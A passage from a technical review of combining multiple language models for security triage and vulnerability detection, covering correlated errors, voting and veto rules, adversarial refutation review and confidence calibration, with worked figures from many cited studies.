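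Pairwise correlation does not determine β. Take three models that are each wrong on 20 of 100 cases, with every pair wrong together on 8. The correlation is (0.08 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.25, and the panel is worth two effective votes. Both of these panels fit that description:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 0 cases | 8 cases |
| Exactly two wrong | 24 | 0 |
| Exactly one wrong | 12 | 36 |
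| None wrong | 64 | 56 |
| Ceiling, 1 − β | 100% | 92% |
| Majority vote right | 76% | 92% |

In panel A, at least one member always has the right answer, yet the vote does worse than any member alone (80%). In panel B, the vote gains 12 points and reaches the ceiling. A team that has measured only pairs of models cannot tell which kind of panel it has. It needs labelled cases to count joint failures and test the vote.

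Chen counted the competition mathematics questions from the MATH-500 set that all of 67 models got wrong. The models came from 21 providers and included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 330 questions that every model had answered, all 67 were wrong on 17 (5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all be wrong on only 2.1%. In a separate set of 63 hard programming problems, graded by running the code, 18 models all failed on the same five (7.9%).

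A high ceiling does not guarantee that a team can get near it. The best single model scored 83.6% on MATH-500, so a perfect router could have added 11.2 points. Chen built four routers for a smaller pool of 15 models, and the best achieved 9% of the possible gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. One of the four used GPT-5-mini to choose a model for each question, and it always picked the one with the best overall score. In the nine-judge study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, so the ceiling was 94.9%. Most of the panel's errors were therefore on items where at least one judge was right but outvoted.

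Whether every model gets the same question wrong depends a good deal on the form of the question. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to questions from the same set, all of them failed on 10 of 79. When there are only a few options, at least one model in a large pool will usually choose the right one.

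The ceiling is least informative for yes-or-no triage, where the verdict is either "vulnerable" or "benign". A model that always answers "vulnerable" and another that always answers "benign" have a co-failure rate of zero, but the pair is useless. The ceiling is more useful for scanning, where a model has to find the flaw itself.

### How models come to share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They did so 60% of the time across 71 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 33% expected from random choice, and 42% of the time across 349 models on another, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose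 the same wrong option more than 99% of the time, so adding both to a voting panel would amount to counting one vote twice.

More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Some of this overlap may be harmless, since strong models mostly miss the hardest questions and the mislabelled ones. Even so, voting among the best available models can improve accuracy less than their individual scores suggest.

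With only two possible verdicts, models that are both wrong always agree, so what matters is how often both are wrong. For error rates p₁ and p₂, that probability is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both error rates at 20% and ρ = 0.25, each term contributes four percentage points to the total. Lowering the error rates therefore reduces both terms, while lowering the correlation reduces only one.

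Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that mixing model families can do little to reduce shared errors. They had 15 open models judge factual claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is far more useful than checking that its models come from different families.

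A team can detect some shared errors without labelled cases. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model separately about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models both do so, they share an error. In the models' text answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could show that at least 11% were. The check misses every case where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and these are the dangerous cases in triage.

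### Panels that did help

A vote among different models can still beat a vote among repeated runs of one model if the models are about equally accurate. Chen compared votes among six models of similar accuracy with votes among repeated samples from the best one. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 across different models and 0.80 across repeated samples. With three votes each, the mixed panel was ahead by an average of 2.7 points and led in all 60 ways of dividing the samples. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the lead shrank to 2.0 points and was no longer statistically significant.

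Without the matching, two weak models can outvote a strong one, and majority voting did worse than the best single model. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, the vote scored on average 2 points below the trio's best member on easier questions and 10 points below on harder ones.

Choosing panel members for diversity also helped in two studies outside security. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate how differently two models write by compressing their responses together and separately. Responses that share more structure compress better together. After correcting for length and character frequencies, they scored 38 models on their answers to 100 open-ended prompts and picked the most diverse panels of five. Under a three-of-five rule, these panels gave about 10% fewer wrong answers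 than random panels of similar ability, and slightly more right ones. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not have the same effect. The compression method needs no labelled cases, which would suit a security team that has few.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use labelled cases. Their procedure builds a panel one model at a time, always adding the model whose answers provide the most information about the truth beyond what the chosen models already provide. On medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews, this did better than choosing the most accurate models for the same number of queries. Turkmen et al. also prove that choosing the most accurate models would be optimal if errors were independent.

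Even a well-chosen panel runs into a floor. Let every model have accuracy α, and let ρ now stand for the correlation between the hidden scores that, in their statistical model, decide whether each model errs. As the panel grows without limit, its error rate approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. With α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5 this comes to about 12%. Infinitely many models would remove less than half of a single model's errors.

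### Security panels on older models and data

The most direct test on vulnerability detection is *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* by Sun, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained five open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters to classify C and C++ functions on three long-used datasets. Nearly half the functions in Devign are vulnerable, compared with about a tenth in ReVeal. For BigVul, the models also had to name the type of flaw.

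Stacking is the only one of their methods that combines different models. It trains a small additional classifier on the five models' outputs. Boosting trains successive copies of a single model, each focusing on the examples that earlier copies got wrong. The scores below are F1 scores, calculated as 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. For BigVul, they are averaged over flaw types.

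| Dataset | Best single model | Stacking, five models | Boosting, StarCoder2-15B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 61.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 |
| ReVeal | 35.2 | 32.7 | 40.3 |
| BigVul | 49.5 | 49.3 | 53.7 |

Stacking raised the score by two points on the balanced data but lowered it by two and a half on ReVeal, whose base rate is closer to that of real code. Boosting one model beat the five-model panel on all three datasets. Retraining can change a model's systematic errors, but it requires thousands of labelled functions. The models are several generations old, so the scores themselves mean little today.

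The models in a vote can also differ in the input they receive. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) combines one model trained on source code, one on its syntax tree (the code's grammatical structure) and one on its control flow (the orders in which its steps can run). A two-of-three vote improved on the source-code model alone by about 2%. Reporting a function if either the source-code model or both of the others flagged it raised the improvement to about 5%. This rule did better than the plain vote because the source-code model, which has the most information, could flag a function without agreement from another model.

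The closest evidence for triage is *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction* by Soltaniani, Razzaq and Ghafari (2026). They asked 2025 versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether bug reports from five software projects described security problems. Depending on the project, both models were right on 68% to 87% of the reports, and only one of them was right on roughly 10% to 26%. The researchers suggest that combining the two could therefore improve results, but they did not test this.

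Their figures for one project, the database Derby, are detailed enough to work out what a vote would have done. The test set had 97 security reports, of which Gemini found 66 and GPT-4.1 found 25. GPT-4.1 missed all 31 of the reports that Gemini missed. Of GPT-4.1's 20 false positives, 19 were also Gemini's. Accepting a report that either model flags would therefore give Gemini's list plus one false positive, and requiring both would give GPT-4.1's list without that false positive. On Derby, the two models differed mostly in how readily they flagged reports, and a vote cannot turn that difference into new information. The other projects may differ.

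A panel can also fail because its members are bad at the task. The Python detector in *Recall Without Discrimination* has four agents that look for different kinds of problem (they may all run on the same model). Flagging code when any agent reported a problem caught 82.7% of vulnerable samples, but also flagged 85.0% of harmless ones. A weighted vote lowered the figures to 37.7% and 35.3%. Both rules flagged harmless code about as often as vulnerable code, so the choice of rule changed little besides the number of samples flagged.

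### Newer panels for finding vulnerabilities

Studies from 2026 are more encouraging about recall. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small models on 95 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in eight open-source projects, giving each model the files that contained the flaw. Four runs of the best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 vulnerabilities. One run each of GPT-5.6 luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash found 68 on average. The difference is small, and the researchers chose the four models after seeing the results; they call this analysis exploratory. Twelve runs spread over three cheap models found 70 for $66, about half the $128 cost of the four GPT-5.6 luna runs.

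All ten models missed the same 11 of the 95 vulnerabilities when given a generated briefing on the code, and nine of the 11 were in programs written in C. The researchers work for AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability detection and whose own system originally found all 95. They measured only recall and counted a vulnerability as found if any run found it, so the results show what a panel of models can find before anyone has sorted out the false positives.

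*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* reports similar results for larger models and flaws that were not yet public. Its 24 configurations, run twice each on one production codebase, together found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best, GLM-5.3, found 160 (60.4%) in its two runs. Thirty-eight flaws were each found by only one model, so a rule requiring two models to agree would have discarded all 38. The total of 265 is incomplete. The study confirmed 841 defects, including both security flaws and ordinary bugs, and all 24 configurations missed 65 of them in both runs.

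To choose k, a team also needs to know how often different models raise the same false finding. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports harmless C functions that every frontier model in its test called vulnerable, so even requiring a unanimous vote would not have removed those false findings. Its comparison favours the authors' own security model, which reportedly judged those functions correctly. But the frontier models' tendency to flag code extended beyond those functions. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 60% of all samples, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 64.7%.

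Different models also miss the same flaws, such as the WordPress flaw that six models overlooked in 90 attempts. *QuiLL* (2025) found that older models tended to explain the same known vulnerabilities correctly and fail on the same others. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), all three models consistently missed four classes of vulnerability. The flaws they missed included errors in business logic (the rules of what an application should allow) and ways to exhaust a server's resources. The researchers attribute this partly to their prompt, which leaned heavily towards authorisation flaws, as the models did. Models given the same prompt can share errors caused by it, and replacing one of the models would not remove those errors. The researchers' proposed remedies include giving the agents vulnerability feeds, maps of the software's dependencies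 and notes on which internal data is sensitive.

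## Reviewing models told to refute a finding

In the Snyk experiment, all 25 model scans of one application reported an SQL injection that anyone who read the function dbQuery could have dismissed, because the function never contacts a database. In adversarial review, one model proposes a finding and others receive instructions to disprove it. One sound objection is enough to reject the finding, even if 25 endorsements would outvote it.

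A vulnerability exists if any input causes harm, so one working example proves it. Soundly refuting a finding is harder than it looks, because the reviewing model has to show that no input causes the harm. It can do this by pointing to code that blocks every harmful input, but one failed attack is not enough.

### Why models need an instruction to disagree

Models that aren't told to refute a finding tend to accept what they review. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of model-written comments on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones.

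Models that review code directly seem to have the opposite fault. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that they often reject correct programs. A replication with newer models, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), found that asking for an explanation and a fix along with the verdict raised the rate of false rejections by 5.4 percentage points, with increases ranging from 2.6 points for GPT-6 Luna to 8.3 for Qwen 3.8 Flash. When a model checks a vulnerability finding, a tendency to agree and a tendency to find fault with code both lead it to endorse the finding mistakenly.

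The four-agent Python detector in the previous section flagged 85% of the harmless samples, which were fixed versions of vulnerable functions. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) presents the detector's 82.7% recall with Claude Opus 4.5 as a success because it slightly exceeds that of a GPT-3.5 model trained for the task. But the detector's precision of 48.8% is below the base rate of 49.5%, so a report from it is no evidence that the code is vulnerable. Flagging every sample would have produced a better F1 score, 66% against 61%. The fixed version often differs from the vulnerable one by a single validation call, and the agents flagged the dangerous operation in both.

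MultiVer's agents never try to refute one another. Systems whose agents argue or check a hypothesis do somewhat better on PrimeVul, a set of 435 pairs of functions. The two functions in each pair share at least 80% of their text, according to *Let the Trial Begin* (2025). That paper's mock court, VulTrial, has one agent accuse the code, another defend it and others decide. In tests by *VulAgent* (2025) with GPT-4o, VulTrial judged both functions correctly in 18.6% of pairs and got both the wrong way round in 11.4%. Coin tosses would give 25% for each, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone. VulAgent, which forms a hypothesis about a flaw and then tries to validate it, had a wider gap (26.6% and 10.1%). A more recent debate system, in *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), judged both functions correctly in 40% of pairs, an improvement that still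 leaves at least one wrong verdict in most pairs.

### The Refute-or-Promote campaign

The fullest account of adversarial review on real software is *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), one person's field report on 31 days of work. The seven targets included the encryption libraries OpenSSL and wolfSSL, the file-system library libfuse and the colour-management library lcms2. The process rejected about 135 of about 171 candidate findings, or 79%.

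The process has four stages. In stage A, one agent, the advocate, argues that the candidate is a vulnerability, and two opponents try to refute it. The opponents see only the claim, so the advocate's reasoning cannot influence them. A candidate survives if the advocate has a plausible way to exploit it and neither opponent produces a refutation grounded in the code. Stage B uses two advocates and three opponents, and gives each opponent different information. One gets everything gathered so far, one gets only the claim, and a stronger model gets a selective summary. Stage C requires a practical test and reconsiders the severity rating, which went down in eight of nine measured cases. In stage D, a model from another developer criticises the finding, working from a short summary.

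Stage D rejected about five candidates that had passed every other check. On libfuse, the outside model also found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude reviewers had approved.

Agarwal never ran the process with a stage removed, so each stage's contribution is unknown. Agarwal estimated the rejection rates afterwards, by sorting the work into stages that had taken shape during the campaign, at 63% for stage A and 42% of the remainder for stage B. Applied to 171 candidates, these rates account for about 134 of the 135 rejections, which is inconsistent with the five credited to stage D. Two targets, lcms2 and wolfSSL, went through the settled process, which rejected 25 of their 30 candidates.

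A reviewer that rejected everything would have a 100% rejection rate, so a high rate does not measure accuracy. Acceptance by outsiders is better evidence, and the campaign led to four CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) and eight other security-related fixes that maintainers merged. Agarwal chose the targets, overrode some verdicts and wrote new rules after failures, so the results reflect the operator's experience as well as the method.

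In the two most instructive cases, the models agreed unanimously and were wrong. In the first OpenSSL campaign, more than 80 agents endorsed a padding oracle, a flaw in which a program's responses reveal whether a decrypted message has the right format. An attacker can use these responses to work out the message's content. Ten agents assigned to review the finding, including one running on a stronger model, all confirmed it.

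The reported flaw did not exist. The agents had assumed that valid padding means the program has recovered the real key to the content. This is true of the original message, but an attacker's altered copy with valid padding yields a wrong key, which then fails a later check. From outside, that failure looks the same as invalid padding. In a fresh session, a three-case test on a compiled copy of OpenSSL returned identical values for both wrong-key cases. Agarwal then made practical testing compulsory.

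In the second case, by contrast, reviewers unanimously rejected a real integer overflow (a calculation whose result is too large for the space reserved for it) in lcms2. They argued that triggering it needed a file of at least 174 MB, which an attacker could not plausibly deliver. Agarwal overrode them after another agent, tasked instead with searching the possible dimensions of the data, found a 4.8 KB trigger. The flaw became CVE-2026-41254. The reviewers had given a specific, technical reason, but it ruled out only large inputs.

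### Whether instructed disagreement is independent evidence

A reviewer's rejection is evidence against a finding only if the reviewer is more likely to reject false findings than real ones. If it rejects a false finding with probability w and a real one with probability v, a rejection multiplies the odds that the finding is false by w/v. *RedDebate* (2025), a system for debating unsafe answers, includes a "devil" agent whose prompt tells it to disagree with the others whether or not they are right. If the agent obeys, w and v are both 1, so its verdict carries no information and is not the second, independent opinion that adversarial review is sometimes said to provide. Its arguments may still be useful, because someone can check them.

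Most instructions are less extreme, but a role can still affect the verdict. *When Roles Fail* (2026), a study of political statements, found that a model told to act as a critic did not reliably abandon that role when the facts supported the statement. Agarwal's requirement that refutations be grounded in code is a sensible response, since others can then check the reasons given.

Telling a model to refute a finding also doesn't give it new knowledge. The ten OpenSSL reviewers made the same mistaken assumption about padding as the agents that proposed the flaw, and telling them to be critical could not correct it because they lacked the relevant fact. Designers therefore also try to make reviewers more independent by using a fresh session and a different model.

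A reviewer in a fresh session doesn't see the reasoning that led to the original verdict. Reviewing in the same session can introduce more errors than it fixes. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 triaged 1,247 alerts and then reviewed its own verdicts. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

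The evidence that a fresh session fixes this is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. The first version of the paper reported that fresh sessions beat same-session review (p = 0.008), a result that Agarwal cites. Song later excluded a run with untrustworthy records, leaving F1 scores of 28.6 for fresh sessions and 27.1 for same-session review, which is not a significant difference. Fresh sessions clearly beat a second review in the same session, which scored 21.7. A reviewer in a fresh session still has to read the claim, and *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report itself may bias a model judging it.

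*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gave the same material to a different model, GPT-5.4. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Claude did better than GPT-5.4 when both saw only the code. The experiment was small, and an unaudited program did the scoring.

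In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much the share of correct answers rose when a reviewing model discarded answers it judged wrong. The share rose most when the reviewer came from a different family than the model that answered, and least when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. None of the tasks involved security, but choosing a reviewer from another family is a reasonable default.

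### What a wrong veto costs

A veto rule rejects a finding if any reviewer, or some small number of them, rejects it. If m reviewers err independently, a real finding survives with probability (1 − v)^m and a false one with probability (1 − w)^m. Take 100 findings, of which 20 are real, with v = 0.1 and w = 0.6:

| Rule | Real findings kept | False findings kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 80 | 20% |
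| One reviewer | 18 | 32 | 36% |
| Two of three must reject | 19.4 | 28.2 | 41% |
| Any of three can reject | 14.6 | 5.1 | 74% |
| Any of five can reject | 11.8 | 0.8 | 94% |

If a single rejection is enough to discard a finding, five reviewers that each correctly accept 90% of real flaws will together discard 41% of them, assuming their errors are independent. If the errors are systematic, so that every reviewer rejects the same flaws, adding reviewers makes no difference.

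Real judges are far from independent. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 14 judges rejected 19.2% of invalid comments. Letting any four judges reject a comment raised this to 30.9%. The four-vote rule still accepted 95.5% of valid comments, but it also accepted more than two thirds of the invalid ones.

The loss of real findings can be much larger. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, each model rechecked its own findings in a separate session, without an order to refute them. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, but later checks showed that 680 (55%) described real defects. Many were duplicates of reports that the same model had kept. With duplicates removed and each configuration counted separately, the models kept 3,979 confirmed defects and lost 455, or about 10% of the real defects they had found, including both security flaws and ordinary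 bugs.

A pipeline that reviews only positive findings cannot recover flaws the first model missed, and each rejection can discard a real flaw. OpenAnt (Korda and Evron, 2026) also reviews code that the first model judged safe. Its reviewer plays a remote attacker who has only a browser and no administrator password. It must try several kinds of attack before it rejects a finding, because the developers found that reviewers who tried only one often missed flaws. But the limits on the attacker mean that the reviewer should reject any flaw that requires access to the server, even a serious one.

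Designers must also decide what happens when a reviewer fails to answer. Jain and colleagues initially got no usable label for 9.7% of judgements, mostly because of formatting errors. *QASecClaw* (2026), which filters static-analysis warnings, keeps every warning in the batch if the reviewing model crashes, times out or returns malformed output. Treating such failures as rejections would discard real vulnerabilities without review.

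### An investigator, a reviewer and a judge

A system can let a judge weigh the reviewer's objection instead of giving the reviewer a veto. Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA, which triages alerts this way. An investigator searches the logs and commits to a verdict with cited evidence. A reviewer sees the verdict and the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, and objects if the evidence contradicts the verdict or something important is missing. A judge then decides or orders another round of investigation, up to a limit of three. To close an alert, the judge needs evidence that the activity is harmless or a sufficiently complete search, so an empty search result alone is not enough.

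With GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%) in a set of 1,247 alerts, while the best of five simpler methods missed 40.4%. AIDA sent 18.4% of the alerts to analysts, and 94.8% of those were attacks.

The reviewer and judge did not recover the missing attacks, however. The judge overturned the investigator 31 times and was right every time, but all 31 were harmless alerts that the investigator wanted to escalate. A test on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, separates the roles:

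| Roles used | Attacks caught | False positives | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and reviewer | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

Giving the reviewer the final decision was significantly worse than using all three roles. Removing the reviewer did not significantly change the results and cut token use by more than half. The investigator alone caught as many attacks as the full system, so most of the improvement in recall probably comes from how AIDA gathers evidence before the review step.

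The main test set was also easier than it seems, because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false positives, a better result than AIDA's. Performance also depends heavily on the choice of model. On the 300 alerts, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's F1 score of 0.952, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.098.

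A second scenario had different attacks, which made up about 6% of its 337 alerts. AIDA caught all but one. For the one it missed, the investigator searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once, and found nothing except the original alert. The reviewer, which cannot run its own searches, accepted the investigator's dismissal, and so did the judge.

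## Confidence scores and how well they match reality

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that accompanies a verdict and should equal the probability that the verdict is right. The attack that AIDA dismissed could still have gone to an analyst if the verdict had come with a low score.

### Where the number comes from

Software can turn a model's token probabilities into a confidence score. If the verdict is a single token, the software takes the scores s₁ and s₂ of "vulnerable" and "benign" and calculates exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)). For an answer of n tokens, multiplying the token probabilities p₁ to pₙ gives the probability of the whole text, but a long answer then scores lower than a short one with the same meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) describes the usual remedy, the geometric mean (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n). The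 model already computes token probabilities when it generates an answer, but many commercial models don't return them (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026, *Pinocchio*).

These probabilities also measure how likely the wording is, so a false sentence can score well if its wording is ordinary. *Code-MUE* (2026) makes the same point about programs, which can be wrong even when every token is likely. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can distort the probabilities further. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a confidence score that such a model states in words can be more reliable than these probabilities.

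Any model can be prompted to state its confidence as a number, which uses a few extra tokens, or one more call if the prompt is separate. The software has to track which verdict the number refers to, because 0.95 on "legitimate" means a 0.05 probability of phishing. The number is generated text like the rest of the answer, so an attacker who controls part of the input may be able to influence it. Some systems request something narrower than overall certainty. *RuleForge* (2026), which writes rules for detecting web attacks, has Claude 3.7 Sonnet score each rule's sensitivity and specificity separately, then multiplies the two scores. One of its questions is how likely the rule is to target a feature that merely correlates with the vulnerability.

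Agreement among sampled answers gives a third kind of score. For a yes-or-no verdict, the score is the vote share over repeated runs. For free text, software first has to group the answers by meaning, and the best-known method is semantic entropy. A small language-inference model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. A group with a share P of the answers adds −P log P to the entropy. The entropy is zero when all n answers mean the same and reaches its maximum, log n, when they all differ in meaning. Bouchard and Chauhan divide the entropy by log n and subtract the result from 1 to get a confidence score between 0 and 1.

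Suppose that, of six reports on one function, four describe an SQL injection, one describes a missing login check and one finds nothing. The entropy is 0.87 out of a maximum of 1.79, so the confidence score is 0.52. Calculating it requires six answers instead of one, plus the comparisons. Grouping programs by their text works badly, because a harmless rewording and a critical logic error can change the text equally. *Code-MUE* therefore runs the programs and groups them by what they do. As with votes, an error repeated in every answer still gets a score of 1.

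The last option is a separate predictor that learns from graded answers. Hayes and colleagues trained a small open model on responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The predictor reads a question and a response, then outputs a token for "correct" or "incorrect". The score is the relative probability of the two tokens.

| Source | Access needed | Extra cost per verdict |
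|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A provider that returns them | None |
| Stated number | Any model | A few tokens or one call |
| Agreement | Any model, with some randomness | Several more answers and their comparison |
| Separate predictor | The text of the case and answer, plus graded cases for training | One run of a small model |

### Calibration and discrimination

Scores are calibrated if 80% of the verdicts scored 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other value. To check this, researchers sort verdicts into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its share of right verdicts. Here are 100 invented triage verdicts:

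| Score | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each bin's share of the verdicts: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.115. The model is overconfident in the two upper bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest.

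The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence score and y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so it needs no bins. A wrong verdict at 0.95 adds 0.90 to the sum, while a right one adds only 0.0025. The 100 verdicts have a Brier score of 0.203, and lower is better.

Replacing every score with 0.74, the overall share of right verdicts, lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.192, both better than the model's results. Yet a constant score can't help an analyst find the 26 wrong verdicts. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that a constant score equal to the average accuracy is perfectly calibrated and uninformative. The rule from the base-rate example that closes every alert unread would also be calibrated in this sense if it attached 0.999 to each verdict, although it misses every attack.

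The constant lacks discrimination, the ability to give right verdicts higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A constant gets 0.5, a perfect ranking gets 1, and the invented model gets 0.59.

Real models come close to stating a constant confidence. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven open models on multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly with an ECE of only 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509. Each model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00, regardless of size. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their higher accuracy was closer to the confidence they always stated.

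*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that ECE can be substantially biased and depends on the choice of bins, and uses the Brier score as a main measure instead. Studies that report only ECE also don't show whether confidence scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones.

### Stated confidence in the security of generated code

The most detailed measurements on a security task come from Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*. They gave three models 100 Python tasks, each designed to invite a specific type of vulnerability. Each model wrote 12,000 programs, with 20 per task at each of six temperatures. A program counted as secure if it passed every functional test and no exploit test succeeded. They then asked the model, in a separate call, how likely its code was to be secure.

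| Model | Secure programs | ECE | Insecure with a score of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 0.46 | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 0.25 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 0.41 | 38.3% |

Sampling temperature made little difference: the ECE ranged from about 0.25 to 0.48 across all settings and models.

The last column is a share of all programs, so it understates the risk of trusting a high score. Only 14% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure, so at most 14% were both secure and high-scoring. At least 33.9 / (33.9 + 14), or 71%, of its high-scoring programs were therefore insecure. The same calculation gives at least 51% for Gemini and 86% for Qwen. (The paper's own discussion puts GPT-4o-mini's figure at about 33%, which confuses the two shares.)

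Part of the miscalibration arose because the prompt told the model to assume that the code worked, while the tests counted broken code as insecure. When the researchers kept only programs that passed the functional tests, the ECE fell to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.15 for Gemini and 0.29 for Qwen. These values are still poor, but they are a fairer estimate of how far the models misjudged security itself.

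The other sources of confidence did not solve the problem. Token probabilities, available for two of the models, had an ECE of about 0.80 because they were high for nearly every program. Asking the model to list possible vulnerabilities before giving a number produced a much lower ECE. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 0.55 at temperature zero to 0.12 at temperature 0.6, mostly because the model gave lower numbers, which suits a task where 86% of programs fail. Its Brier score at temperature 0.6 was 0.15, worse than the 0.12 it would have achieved by giving every program a score of 0.14.

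The study's sample-based score had an ECE of almost exactly zero because of how the researchers defined it. They ran the security tests on all 20 programs for a task and gave each program a score equal to the share that passed. If 4 of the 20 passed, all 20 got a score of 0.2, which matched the 20% that were secure. The score can be used to rank tasks by difficulty, but not to choose which programs to keep, because all 20 have the same score. Calculating it also requires the test results, which already show which programs passed.

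Calibration was worse on 125 tasks from real software projects in C, Java, PHP and Python, where the models had to patch a known vulnerability. The ECE rose to between 0.70 and 0.73, and 70% to 83% of all patches were both insecure and scored at least 0.8. Many of these patches failed to build, which made them insecure by definition. Among the patches that built, the ECE was 0.50 to 0.52, which is slightly above GPT-4o-mini's 0.46 on the small tasks but double Gemini's small-task figure. The paper's headline comparison shows a steeper decline because it uses lower small-task figures than those in the main results. Repairing an existing project also differs from writing a new function, so the size of the codebase may not explain the whole difference.

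### Measurements on newer models

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were already old when that study ran in February 2026. Newer models score better on some tasks, but the improvement is uneven.

The most recent security test, *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, November 2026), had three language models classify 1,500 emails, 49% of them phishing. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, 0.18 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 0.22 for Llama 4 Maverick. Their Brier scores of 0.18 to 0.23 beat the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get, so their confidence scores carried some information. Jev 1.13, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, did about as well as Nemotron. The dataset has no record of who labelled the emails or how. The models saw only fields such as the sender, the subject and a count of spelling errors, so the results may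 not carry over well to filters that read whole messages.

In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked 247 candidate passwords and keys that another model had found in public web applications. It accepted 207 and marked 195 of those as high confidence. Requiring high confidence would remove only 12 more candidates, so the confidence rating barely distinguishes between the accepted ones.

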